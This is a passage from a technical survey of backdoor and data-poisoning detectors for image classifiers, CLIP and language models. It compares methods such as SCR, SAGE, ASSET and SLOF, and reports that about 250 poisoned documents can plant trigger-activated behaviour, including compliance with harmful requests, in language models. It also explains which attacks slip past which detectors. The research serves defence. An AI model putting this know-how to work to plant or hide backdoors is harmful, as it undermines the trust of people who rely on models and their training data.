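Reconstruction matters most on the datasets with many classes. Subtracting a single reference works poorly, probably because the residual then includes that reference's peculiarities.

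The last row shows that SCR depends on selecting the right classes, since without this step it flagged about half of all clean images. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR fits the shift to the examples under inspection, so even in a clean class it finds a direction in which those examples happen to score highly. SCR doesn't use the references in that fit, so they score lower and make the threshold too low.

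### Nine detectors on the same attacks

Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors on twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Two of the eight, PSBD and SAM-Beatrix, were not covered earlier. PSBD uses changes in the network's predictions when random neurons are switched off. SAM-Beatrix runs Beatrix on a network trained in a way that amplifies the effects of a backdoor. The table gives average true and false positive rates, and its last column counts the CIFAR-10 attacks in which a method found less than 80% of the poison.

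| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Attacks missed, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% | 7 |
| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% | 7 |
| AGPD | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% | 4 |
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% | 3 |
| Confusion training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 2 |
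| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% | 4 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% | 5 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 2 |
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 0 |

SCR found at least 98% of the poison in every attack. The other methods' averages mostly combine near-perfect results with complete failures. For example, SCAn found at least 90% of the poison in five CIFAR-10 attacks, with no false alarms, but failed to identify the target class in the other seven, all of which were among the eight attacks with only 1% or 2% poison. Yuan and colleagues had also found that SCAn identified the target class less than 20% of the time on CIFAR-10 at 1% poison.

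At the same overall poison rate, poison makes up more of the target class on datasets with more classes. If 1% of the images are poisoned, the target class has 500 poisoned and about 5,000 clean images on CIFAR-10, 500 of each on CIFAR-100, and 1,000 poisoned and 500 clean on Tiny ImageNet. This probably explains some of SPECTRE's results. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, but in a fixed-patch attack on Tiny ImageNet, it still removed about 508 poisoned images and 495 clean ones, nearly every clean image in the class. With poison in the majority, SPECTRE seems to have treated the poison as normal and the clean images as outliers.

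FLARE did far worse here than in its own tests:

| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | Found in FLARE's own test, 10% poison | Found in Yang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100% | 7.0%, with 1% poison |
| Blended image | 100% | 97.8%, with 1% poison |
| Different for each image | 99.98% | 0.9%, with 5% poison |
| Warping | 98.1% | 1.4%, with 5% poison |

The lower poison rates cannot fully explain the difference, because FLARE also reports detection close to 100% for the patch and the image-specific trigger with as little as 2% poison.

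In many of the attacks that FLARE missed, it appears to have mistaken a whole clean class for the poison, which is the error that leaving out the last layers should prevent. It flagged about 10% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which are the shares of a single class in datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. Han and colleagues saw a similar result on four clean-label backdoors. After they cleaned CIFAR-10 with FLARE and retrained, the attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, but ordinary accuracy fell to 46–55%. Removing four or five whole classes would lower accuracy to about that level.

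Yang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and some of their settings may have favoured SCR. They gave every method that uses clean images 30 per class, or 300 in total on CIFAR-10, while Qi and colleagues had used 2,000 for confusion training. Each attack also had only one target class. SCR looks for a class that differs from the rest, so an all-to-all attack could defeat it by shifting every class. FLARE and AGPD both did well against all-to-all attacks in their own tests, but this comparison did not test SCR against them.

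### How many of the flagged images are clean

In the fixed-patch attack on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. SCR detected 98.2% of them and wrongly flagged 1.02% of the clean images. It therefore flagged about 491 poisoned images and 505 clean ones, so about half of the flagged images were clean.

The false alarms are also concentrated, because SCR flags images only in the classes it selects. If it selected only the target class, the 505 false alarms would be about a tenth of that class's clean images. On the same assumption, the average false positive rates on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where each class has 500 clean images, would remove more than 40% of the target class's clean images. In one attack on Tiny ImageNet, SCR wrongly flagged about 560 images on average, so it must sometimes have selected a clean class as well.

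After retraining, attack success averaged below 1% on all three datasets, and overall accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of what Yang and colleagues got by removing exactly the poisoned images. Target-class accuracy was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than with exact removal. On datasets without poison, SCR selected no class and removed nothing.

A defender could also inspect the flagged images by hand. In the fixed-patch attack, they would have to check about 1,000 images instead of 50,000, and could recognise most of the poison by its wrong labels. Inspection would help much less with clean-label poison.

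### SAGE: using verified poison as well

SCR uses only clean data as a reference. SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, also uses a few examples confirmed to be poisoned. The default set for CIFAR-10 has two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones.

Twenty-two examples are too few to train a detector, so SAGE compares features without fitting anything to those examples. The features come from a network that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, which the attacker had not altered. They divided each training batch into references and queries. The network had to predict each query's label from its similarity to the references, so it learned to place similar images close together.

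To check an image i, SAGE computes its cosine similarity s_ij to each verified example j. Let g_j be 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability of poison is

ĝ_i = Σ_j exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ s_ij)

where τ, which the network learns in training, controls how much the most similar examples count. SAGE removes the image if ĝ_i is at least 0.5. If an image were equally similar to all 20 clean examples, its similarity to the two poisoned ones would have to be higher by ln(10) / τ. In practice, clean examples from other classes should be less similar and count for less.

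In each of nine tests with triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. Training the feature extractor took half an hour, and cleaning the dataset then took four minutes. The defender can reuse the feature extractor.

SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 90–94% of the time. After SAGE, one still succeeded 13% of the time and the other three 27–46%. This may be partly because the separate feature extractor has never learned the backdoor, so it is unlikely to give the trigger much weight. Against those three, SAGE still reduced attack success more than Activation Clustering, SPECTRE or confusion training did, while keeping accuracy at 94% or more.

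The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly removed about 180–220 images when the examples were spread evenly over the classes, and about 1,500–2,200 when they were chosen randomly. A random choice can leave out the class that contains the poison. Clean images of that class may then resemble the verified poison more than they resemble any of the clean examples.

SAGE also assumes that the verified poison resembles the rest of the poison. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, which might weaken the attack, but they did not test this.

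### What verification costs

Thirty images per class amounts to 300 images on CIFAR-10, 3,000 on CIFAR-100 and 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet. SAGE needs far fewer, but two of them must be poisoned, and the defender has to find those first. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, an inspector who recognizes every poisoned image would have to check about 200 random images to find two. An inspector who misses 86% of them, as professional annotators did with clean-label attacks, would have to check about 1,400.

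Poisoned images that inspectors miss can end up among the supposedly clean examples. If 10% of the target class is clean-label poison and an inspector catches 14% of it, about 8.7% of the images that pass inspection would still be poisoned. SAGE's two clean examples from that class would include a poisoned one about one time in six, and SCR's 30 references would include at least one about 93% of the time. Taking clean examples from a separate, trusted source avoids this problem, but not every defender has one.

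A poisoned reference can harm SCR by helping to reconstruct the trigger's effect, which makes the residuals of poisoned images smaller. It can also raise the threshold. If one of the 30 references scored as high as a typical poisoned image and the rest scored zero, the threshold would be about half that score. With three such references, it would be almost 90% of that score, and ordinary variation among the clean references would push it higher. SCR could then miss much of the poison. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SAGE with poison among its clean examples.

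A defender could instead select the clean examples automatically. Zeng and colleagues designed META-SIFT to do this, using the idea that a network trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned examples. They report that it can reliably pick out a clean subset of about 5% of a dataset, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, which is more than SCR needs. Several existing defences worked at least as well with these images as with randomly chosen clean ones.

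Han and colleagues' results show that META-SIFT's ranking is much less useful for finding poison. They removed the 1,000 images ranked least likely to be clean, which included on average only 24 to 105 of the 500 triggerless poisoned images. A random 1,000 would have included about ten. The other poisoned images ranked higher, but the test does not show whether any ranked high enough to enter the clean subset.

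## 2023–2026: Checking a finished model and the inputs it receives

SCR, SAGE and most earlier detectors examine the training data, which many defenders never see. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) gives the example of a government agency that buys a trained network without the right to inspect its training set. Such defenders have only the finished network and, usually, a small set of clean images. They may want to know whether the network contains a backdoor, or whether a particular input carries a trigger.

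### The smallest shift into each class

The trigger-activated change is the average, over many images, of the shift δ that a trigger causes in the features. A defender who does not have the trigger cannot measure it, but Iwahana and colleagues estimate it from clean images and the final linear layer. As described earlier, they look for the shortest single shift s that sends every clean reference image to class k:

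minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (h(x_i) + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

The features h(x_i) are fixed, so each constraint is linear in the shift s. Minimizing the squared length of s under these constraints is therefore a convex problem with a single best answer, which standard software can find reliably. Searching for a trigger in the pixels has no such guarantee, because the feature extractor is not linear.

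Since only one image matters for each rival class, 2,500 reference images from CIFAR-10 give nine constraints per class instead of 22,500. A solution always exists if the nine vectors w_k − w_j are linearly independent. It has the form

s = Σ_j λ_j (w_k − w_j), with every λ_j ≥ 0

so the software has to find only nine numbers instead of 512. The formula also shows that s has no component in the null space of W. If a trigger moves the features along directions that do not affect the logits, the method cannot recover that part of the movement.

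### A two-class example

The earlier network has three features and two classes, with w_1 = (1, 0, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1, 0). Suppose the reference images of class 1 have features (5, 1, 0) and (6, 1, 0), and those of class 2 have (1, 4, 0) and (2, 4, 0).

To send every image to class 1, the shift must overcome the larger of class 2's two leads, which is 3. The constraint is s_1 − s_2 ≥ 3, and the shortest solution is again (1.5, −1.5, 0), of length 2.12. Sending every image to class 2 means overcoming a lead of 5, which takes a shift of length 3.54.

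Now suppose an attacker trains the network to detect a trigger with the third feature, and w_1 becomes (1, 0, 2). The third feature is 0 for clean images, so their logits stay the same. The constraint for class 1 becomes s_1 − s_2 + 2s_3 ≥ 3. The shortest solution is now (0.5, −0.5, 1), which has length only 1.22 and points mostly along the trigger's feature.

The shift into class 2 also shrinks, from 3.54 to 2.04, because both shifts depend on the same difference between w_1 and w_2. The ratio of the two lengths stays the same, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor. With ten classes, w_1 appears in all nine constraints for class 1 but in only one of the nine for any other class, so the backdoor can shorten the shift into class 1 much more than the others.

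### Testing for an unusually short shift

If a trigger moves every reference image into the target class by the same δ, then δ satisfies all the constraints, so the shortest shift that satisfies them cannot be longer than δ. This limit does not apply to the other classes. Iwahana and colleagues add that δ should be small because attackers keep triggers faint, but this is less convincing because a network can amplify a faint trigger.

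They standardise the length of each class's shift by subtracting the mean over all classes and dividing by the standard deviation. A class is suspicious if the result, z, is below a threshold. They tested six attacks on each of three datasets, with 5% of the training data as the clean reference set.

| Dataset | Lowest z, clean model | z of the target class | Next-lowest z, backdoored models | Threshold |
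|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −0.14 to −0.55 | −2.0 |
| Traffic signs | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −1.25 to −1.52 | −2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −1.94 to −2.61 | −3.5 |

The test identified the target class in all 18 attacks. The false positive rate is much less certain, because the comparison includes only one clean model per dataset. The threshold also has to suit the dataset, since −2.0 would have flagged the clean Tiny ImageNet model. With C classes, z cannot be below −√(C − 1), so a threshold of −2.0 cannot flag anything when C is five or less.

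The attacks were fairly easy to detect because they poisoned 10% of the data and sent images from every other class to the target. On Tiny ImageNet, 10% is 10,000 images, while the target class has only 500 clean ones, so part of the effect could come from the size of the class rather than the trigger. A backdoor that works on only one source class might escape the test, because its δ would not move every reference image into the target class. Iwahana and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

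Two methods from May 2026 look for related signs of a backdoor in the final layer. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* feeds the layer random feature vectors. The target class tends to occupy an enlarged region of feature space, so its logits for these vectors are unusually high. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* reports abnormal weights or biases in the layer, and the network's design determines which of them change.

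### Repairing the network with the recovered shift

After identifying the target class t, Iwahana and colleagues continue training the network on the clean reference images with the loss

loss(h(x), y) + β × loss(h(x) + s_t, y)

where y is the correct label. The second term trains the network to keep the correct label even when the features move as they would with a trigger. The results, averaged over the six attacks, were:

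| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 92.2% | 99.7% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | 94.2% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.2% | 58.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

The weakest result was for a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, where the attack still succeeded 10.9% of the time. Other repair methods did slightly better on two of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM gave higher accuracy (92.9%) and lower attack success (2.0%). On traffic signs, SAU cut attack success to 0.1%, although accuracy fell to 92.9%.

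The repair can work without identifying the target class. When Iwahana and colleagues used the shift of a random class at each training step, average attack success was still below 5% on every dataset. The main drawback was lower accuracy, which fell to 53.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Removing the neurons with the largest shifts was much less effective than retraining and left attack success at 46% on CIFAR-10.

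The size of the reference set mattered most on traffic signs. With 1% of the training data, or about nine images per class, the repair removed the backdoors completely but reduced accuracy to 70.2%.

### How a class's own features can hide a backdoor

Many other detectors also compute a number for each class and look for an outlier. MMBD, for example, searches for an input image that gives each class the largest possible lead over all the others. A backdoor should make an unusually large lead possible, because the search can use the trigger's features as well as those of ordinary images. But a clean class that is very easy to recognise can also reach a large lead, which may raise a false alarm or make the backdoored class look normal.

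Yang, Miller and Kesidis illustrate this with a linear classifier in which each clean class's weight vector is a weighted sum of that class's training examples. For the target class, the sum also includes a poisoned example. For inputs of length 1, a class's highest possible logit equals the length of its weight vector.

Suppose the target class has weights (3, 0, 2), where the 3 comes from its own images and the 2 from the trigger. A clean class has weights (0, 4, 0), all from its own images. For latent vectors of length 1, the highest logits are 3.6 and 4, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search is limited to directions at right angles to each class's own images, the highest logits become 2 and 0, which clearly identifies the target class as backdoored.

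This strict rule would usually fail on a real network. A class with thousands of images and 512 features may leave no direction at right angles to all of them. Class subspace orthogonalization therefore uses a penalty instead:

1. For each class k, learn a mask v_k with a value between 0 and 1 for every feature, using ten clean images of the class. The network should recognise the images from the features that the mask keeps, but not from the rest.
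2. Search for an input that gives class k a large lead, and subtract a penalty if the input's features resemble the masked features of the clean images.
3. Flag the class whose lead is an outlier.

The penalty is the average cosine similarity to the clean images, with negative values counted as zero. It steers the search away from the features that normally identify the class, without changing the network.

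### Detection with very little poison

Yang, Miller and Kesidis made detection difficult by using about the smallest amount of poison that still gave a high attack success rate. For a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, this was 0.1% of the data. They trained ten backdoored networks per attack and ran each detector five times on each network. A detection counted only if the detector identified the right target class. The table averages their results over the attacks of each kind.

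| Dataset | Source classes | MMBD | MMBD with orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 72% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | One | 27% | 70% |
| Traffic signs | All | 64% | 83% |
| Traffic signs | Seven | 46% | 79% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40 classes | All | 69% | 82% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40 classes | Seven | 45% | 75% |

The false alarm rate on clean networks also fell, from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, 24% to 14% on traffic signs, and 22% to 12% on Tiny ImageNet. These rates are rough because they come from only ten clean networks per dataset.

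Some of the attacks with limited source classes used a new kind of poisoning, in which the attacker also adds the trigger to images from other classes but leaves their labels correct. This teaches the network to ignore the trigger on those classes. It also made detection harder. For a one-pixel trigger on seven traffic-sign classes, the improved method's detection rate fell from 96% to 68%.

The method assumes that the trigger's features differ from those of the target class. In a late layer, the similarity between triggered images and the target class's masked features was 0.21 to 0.33 for six of eight attacks, compared with 0.50 to 0.77 among clean images of the target class. It was 0.58 for an attack whose trigger differs for each image and 0.63 for one that reduces the number of colours. These two attacks were among the three the method detected least often on CIFAR-10.

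An attacker who knows about the method could try to increase this similarity. Yang, Miller and Kesidis used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog". As they made the face more visible, the similarity rose from 0.40 to 0.64, but the detection rate fell only from 100% to 90%.

### An unknown class under a known label

*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) applies the same idea to an attack without a trigger. The attacker adds images of something outside the classifier's known classes and labels them as one of those classes. This could teach an access-control system to accept an intruder. Tests on the known classes would show almost nothing wrong, and the defender's clean images would contain no example of the unknown class.

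To simulate the attack, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 with nine known classes, and every image of the tenth class was given the label of one of the nine. The network assigned 93.4% of new images from the tenth class to that label. Its accuracy on the known classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean networks.

To detect the attack, they search for an input that the network classifies confidently even though its features resemble none of the known classes. The search minimises

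C(z) + βH(z)

where C(z) is the average similarity to the masked features of all known classes and H(z) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low for a confident prediction. They run the search from 64 random starting points, discard the results with low confidence, and keep the one with the smallest C(z). If that value is small enough, they flag the network and take the predicted class as the target.

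With 30 clean images per class, this gave an AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on ten classes of Tiny ImageNet. MMBD reached 0.58 and 0.60. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small trigger that works on many images, reached 0.60 and 0.36. Scores could fall below 0.5 because naming the wrong target class counted as a miss.

The search also produces an image, which sometimes resembles the hidden class. When the hidden class was aeroplanes, the images often contained cross shapes similar to a fuselage and wings. Such images could help a defender interpret an alarm.

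The detector is harder to use than these scores suggest. It gives one number for the whole network, so the defender needs other clean networks to determine what value is normal. The hidden class made up half of the examples with the target label, and the detector may do worse when that class is rarer. It could also mistake a legitimate subgroup for a hidden class if the 30 clean images contain no examples of that subgroup.

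### Testing inputs with a limit on false alarms

A defender who cannot tell whether a model is safe can still check each input. Beatrix does this by comparing products of features. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats the check as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the input's features come from the same distribution as those of clean images. The alternative hypothesis is only that they do not, because the defender does not know how triggered images are distributed.

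The defender gives each of n clean validation images a score for how unusual its features are. The threshold is the value for which the share of these scores at or below it is

1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where α is the highest acceptable false positive rate. The square root allows for the error in estimating the distribution of scores from only n images. Xian and colleagues prove that the false positive rate is then at most α, except with a probability of at most δ that the validation images were unrepresentative.

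They use 1,000 validation images by default. If δ is 5%, the square root is about 0.043. For an α of 5%, the threshold must therefore be above 99.3% of the clean scores, so only about seven validation images score higher. The theorem requires α to be greater than the square root, so an α of 1% would require more than 18,400 images.

With fewer images, Xian and colleagues use the highest clean score as the threshold. Their theorem does not cover this case, but the probability that the false positive rate exceeds α can be calculated directly. For n independent scores, it is (1 − α)ⁿ. With 1,000 images and a limit of 1%, this is about 0.004%. A strict limit is therefore possible with 1,000 images, but the high threshold may miss more triggered inputs.

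*IDEA* (2026), which concerns AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses a simpler threshold based on the same principle. This threshold limits the average false positive rate across possible validation sets, but doesn't guarantee that limit for the defender's particular set. None of the six earlier detectors in the paper's comparison originally came with a false positive limit that holds for a finite number of validation images.

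### How Xian and colleagues score an input

The limit holds for any score whose values on clean images are independent and follow the same continuous distribution. Xian and colleagues use the squared distance from the average clean features, after a form of whitening:

(h − μ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (h − μ), with M = (1 − β)S + β (Tr(S) / d) I

Here S is the covariance matrix of the validation features, d is the number of features and I is the identity matrix. The second term makes M more stable, because 1,000 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 512 features accurately.

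The method uses the same images to estimate μ and S and to set the threshold. New clean images will tend to lie slightly further from μ than these images do, so their scores may not follow the same distribution. Xian and colleagues choose β by checking that two separate parts of the validation set have similar scores. Estimating μ and S from one part and setting the threshold with the other would avoid the problem.

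In their experiments, the measured false positive rates closely followed the chosen limits. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the new score's AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.0, while STRIP's ranged from 0.39 to 1.0. STRIP is an older method that overlays each input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same. On traffic signs, the new score's AUROC reached 0.99 for six attacks, but only 0.76 for a clean-label attack and 0.71 for Tang and colleagues' source-specific attack.

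### What the limit does not promise

The theorem limits false alarms but does not limit how many triggered inputs the detector can miss. Even a detector that scored inputs at random would satisfy it. Xian and colleagues state that detection cannot be guaranteed without an assumption about the triggered inputs.

If clean and triggered scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold above 99.3% of clean scores would catch about 80% of triggered inputs at an AUROC of 0.99, but only about 5% at an AUROC of 0.71.

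Xian and colleagues also derive the best possible score for a simplified case where clean data follow a bell curve and the attacker uses a linear classifier. That score measures an input's position along one direction, which depends on the trigger. Defenders don't know the trigger, so the practical score measures distance in every direction, which can lose much of the signal. In the earlier example with groups 4 standard deviations apart, the best rule caught 95% of the poison at a false positive rate of 1%. With 512 independent features, a test of total distance would catch less than 4% at the same false positive rate.

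An attacker can train a network against the detector's score. Xian and colleagues trained one to reduce the distance between clean and triggered features, using the same distance measure as their detector. The detector's AUROC on traffic signs fell to 0.82.

Even the limit on false alarms depends on the validation images being clean and resembling the clean inputs the model will receive. A new camera or different weather could make ordinary inputs look unusual and raise the false positive rate above α. Triggered images in the validation set would lower the false positive rate, because their high scores would raise the threshold.

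*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) reverses the test by making the null hypothesis that an example is poisoned, so the limit applies to the share of poison that the detector misses. This requires a reference set of poisoned examples that are statistically interchangeable with the rest of the poison. The method collects this set in an earlier, coarser detection step, so the limit depends on how well that step works.

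## 2022–2026: Contrastive models and language models

Almost every detector described so far sorts the training examples by label and then looks for poison within each class. Even the film reviews that Chen and colleagues used were labelled positive or negative. Many newer models instead learn from unlabelled images, captioned images, or plain text. Without a fixed list of classes, a detector has to find the poison in one large, varied collection.

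### What takes the place of the final linear layer

CLIP, a widely used contrastive image-text model, has two feature extractors, one for images and one for text. They turn image j and its caption into vectors u_j and v_j with the same number of features. Training takes a batch of pairs and lowers the loss

−log [exp(sim(u_j, v_j) / τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(u_j, v_k) / τ)]

together with a matching term that compares each caption with all the images. Here sim measures similarity and τ is a learned scale. This is the softmax formula again, with caption vectors in place of the weight vectors w_c, but the captions change with every batch. To use CLIP as a classifier, a person writes a caption such as "a photo of a banana" for each class and picks the one most similar to the image. An attacker who wants triggered images classified as bananas therefore pairs them with captions about bananas.

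A language model has a final linear layer with weight matrix W. The model computes a feature vector h from the text so far, and Wh gives a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, W has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Because W has more rows than columns, its null space normally contains only the zero vector, so any shift in h changes the logits at least slightly.

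Detection is difficult in language models because each token serves as the label for the text before it. One document supplies hundreds of feature vectors with many different labels, and the attacker usually wants a behaviour that spans many tokens, such as complying with a harmful request, so no single row of W corresponds to a target class.

### Detectors without labels, and with borrowed features

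In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested seven existing detectors in three settings. In supervised learning, they trained a network from scratch on poisoned, labelled data. In self-supervised learning, they trained the feature extractor on poisoned images without labels, then fitted the final layer to clean labelled images. In transfer learning, they took a network already trained on ImageNet and continued training it on poisoned, labelled data.

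The table gives true and false positive rates on CIFAR-10 for ASSET, the paper's own method, and for five of the seven other methods. The self-supervised column covers only the one attack out of three that worked well, which had a success rate of 81%.

| Method | Supervised, average of 7 attacks | Self-supervised, 1 attack | Transfer, average of 4 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 48.9% / 32.0% | 36.8% / 21.3% | 30.3% / 40.0% |
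| Spectral Signatures | 51.9% / 3.6% | 1.2% / 1.5% | 46.7% / 15.6% |
| SPECTRE | 68.2% / 3.1% | 0.4% / 1.5% | 70.4% / 11.3% |
| Beatrix | 70.4% / 1.5% | 73.4% / 2.8% | 58.5% / 14.5% |
| Confusion training | 83.5% / 5.0% | Needs labels | 63.8% / 5.3% |
| ASSET | 95.8% / 1.5% | 97.4% / 0.7% | 97.2% / 0.5% |

Without labels, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE did worse than random guessing, flagging a smaller share of the poison than of the clean images. Differences between the classes probably explain this. Suppose two equally large classes have means 10 apart. The gap adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 10² = 25 to the variance along the line between them. Poison that makes up 1% of the data and lies just as far from the rest adds only about 1. The principal direction then separates the two classes rather than the poison from the clean images.

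Detection can also fail under transfer learning. When a blended trigger poisoned 20% of the data, Spectral Signatures found 98% of the poison in a network trained from scratch, and Activation Clustering found 97%. When Pan and colleagues trained only the final layer of the ImageNet network, the two methods found 12% and 0.6%. The poison cannot affect h(x) in that case, so the trigger stands out only as far as the features already respond to it, as with SAGE's separately trained extractor.

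### How ASSET forces a difference

ASSET trains a detector network with two opposing goals, using 1,000 clean images that need no labels. On these images, it lowers the variance of the logits,

(1/k) Σ_i (z_i − z̄)²

where k is the number of outputs and z̄ is their average. On the untrusted images, it raises the same quantity. (If the untrusted images have labels, it raises the ordinary classification loss instead.) Clean untrusted images resemble the verified ones, so the two goals roughly cancel out for them. Nothing offsets the second goal for poisoned images. A clean image might end up with logits (2, 2, 2), which have a variance of 0, and a poisoned one with (6, 0, 0), which have a variance of 8.

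If poison is rare, the second goal acts almost entirely on clean images and the difference disappears. For each batch of untrusted images, ASSET therefore trains a small network to tell the batch from verified images, using the outputs of a model trained on the poisoned data. It applies the second goal only to the images this network separates most confidently. To set the threshold for detection, ASSET puts aside the half of the dataset with the highest losses, fits a bell curve to the remaining losses, and flags images whose losses lie far outside the curve. This assumes that at most half of the data is poison.

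ASSET found at least 90% of the poison in every attack in the table. When the attacker knew the defender's networks and clean images, it found between 36% and 98%, depending on the trigger. One such attack still succeeded 58% of the time after ASSET removed the data it had flagged. When the attacker had to guess the network designs, ASSET found at least 83% of the poison.

### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP

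The *ASSET* experiments leave out CLIP, which is especially easy to poison. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on the 2.3 million captioned web images they could still download from CC3M, a public dataset. Poisoning 0.01% of the image-caption pairs, or about 230, with a small patch as the trigger gave an attack success rate of 100%.

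Their detector measures how isolated each image is in feature space. It draws a random batch of 1,024 images and finds each image's k-dist, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with those of the neighbours:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ_o k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

where o runs over the k nearest neighbours of q. An image whose k-dist is twice that of each neighbour scores 2. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data locally occupy.

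Poisoned images form a tight cluster in the whole dataset, as in the early experiments on labelled images, but random batches split it up. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image has a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch, in which case its nearest neighbours are distant clean images. With k set to 16, detection should work as long as a batch contains no more than about 16 poisoned images, a rate of roughly 1.6%. Huang, Erfani and colleagues report success even at 10%, where a batch would contain about 100, but this explanation would apply there only with a larger k.

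With a ResNet-50 as the image extractor, SLOF's AUROC was 0.97 for clean-label poison and at least 0.987 for the nine other attacks. With a vision transformer, it was 0.71 for clean-label poison and between 0.86 and 0.99 for the rest. A defender can choose the better extractor for detection and then train any other network on the cleaned data.

Removing the highest-scoring 1% of pairs was enough to disable the patch backdoor, but this meant discarding 23,000 pairs when only about 230 were poisoned. The loss matters less than it would on CIFAR-10. Even with 10% of the data removed, the retrained models classified clean images about as well as before, partly because the outliers included useless pairs, such as placeholders for images no longer available online.

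### A backdoor that nobody is known to have planted

Huang, Erfani and colleagues also ranked the CC3M images without adding any poison and inspected those with the highest scores. They found near-identical pictures that appeared 798 times with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the share that had been enough for the patch attack to work.

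To test whether models had learned the picture as a trigger, they searched for a pattern that would make a model match any image to this caption. The pattern worked on 92% of ImageNet test images for their own model. A pattern found the same way worked on 99% for a public model from the OpenCLIP project, trained on the related dataset CC12M. These success rates alone are not conclusive, because such a search can also find patterns that fool a model without a backdoor. The search also recovered the birthday-cake picture from both models, which is stronger evidence.

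This is a natural counterpart to the tennis balls and antlers in the work of Khaddaj and colleagues. It also shows that feature-based detection can find a real fault in public data, although a person had to recognise it among the outliers.

### How few documents a language model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage of training data an attacker controls, which researchers had previously used to describe the poisoning of language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training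 tokens.

The result also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. But the behaviours were simple, and further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models receive.

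At such rates, the 2018 methods are unlikely to work. If poison makes up 0.00016% of the data, Tran and colleagues' lemma requires the means of the clean and poisoned representations to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart. This condition is stricter than necessary, but false positives would still be a problem. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million clean documents. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 155,000 of them while searching for 250 poisoned ones.

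### Poisoned text in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, so a defender can examine every example, but reading the text alone may not reveal the poisoned ones. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most configurations of three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found none of 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use the gradient of the final linear layer. For a training answer, this gradient is

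G = Σ_t (p_t − y_t) h_tᵀ

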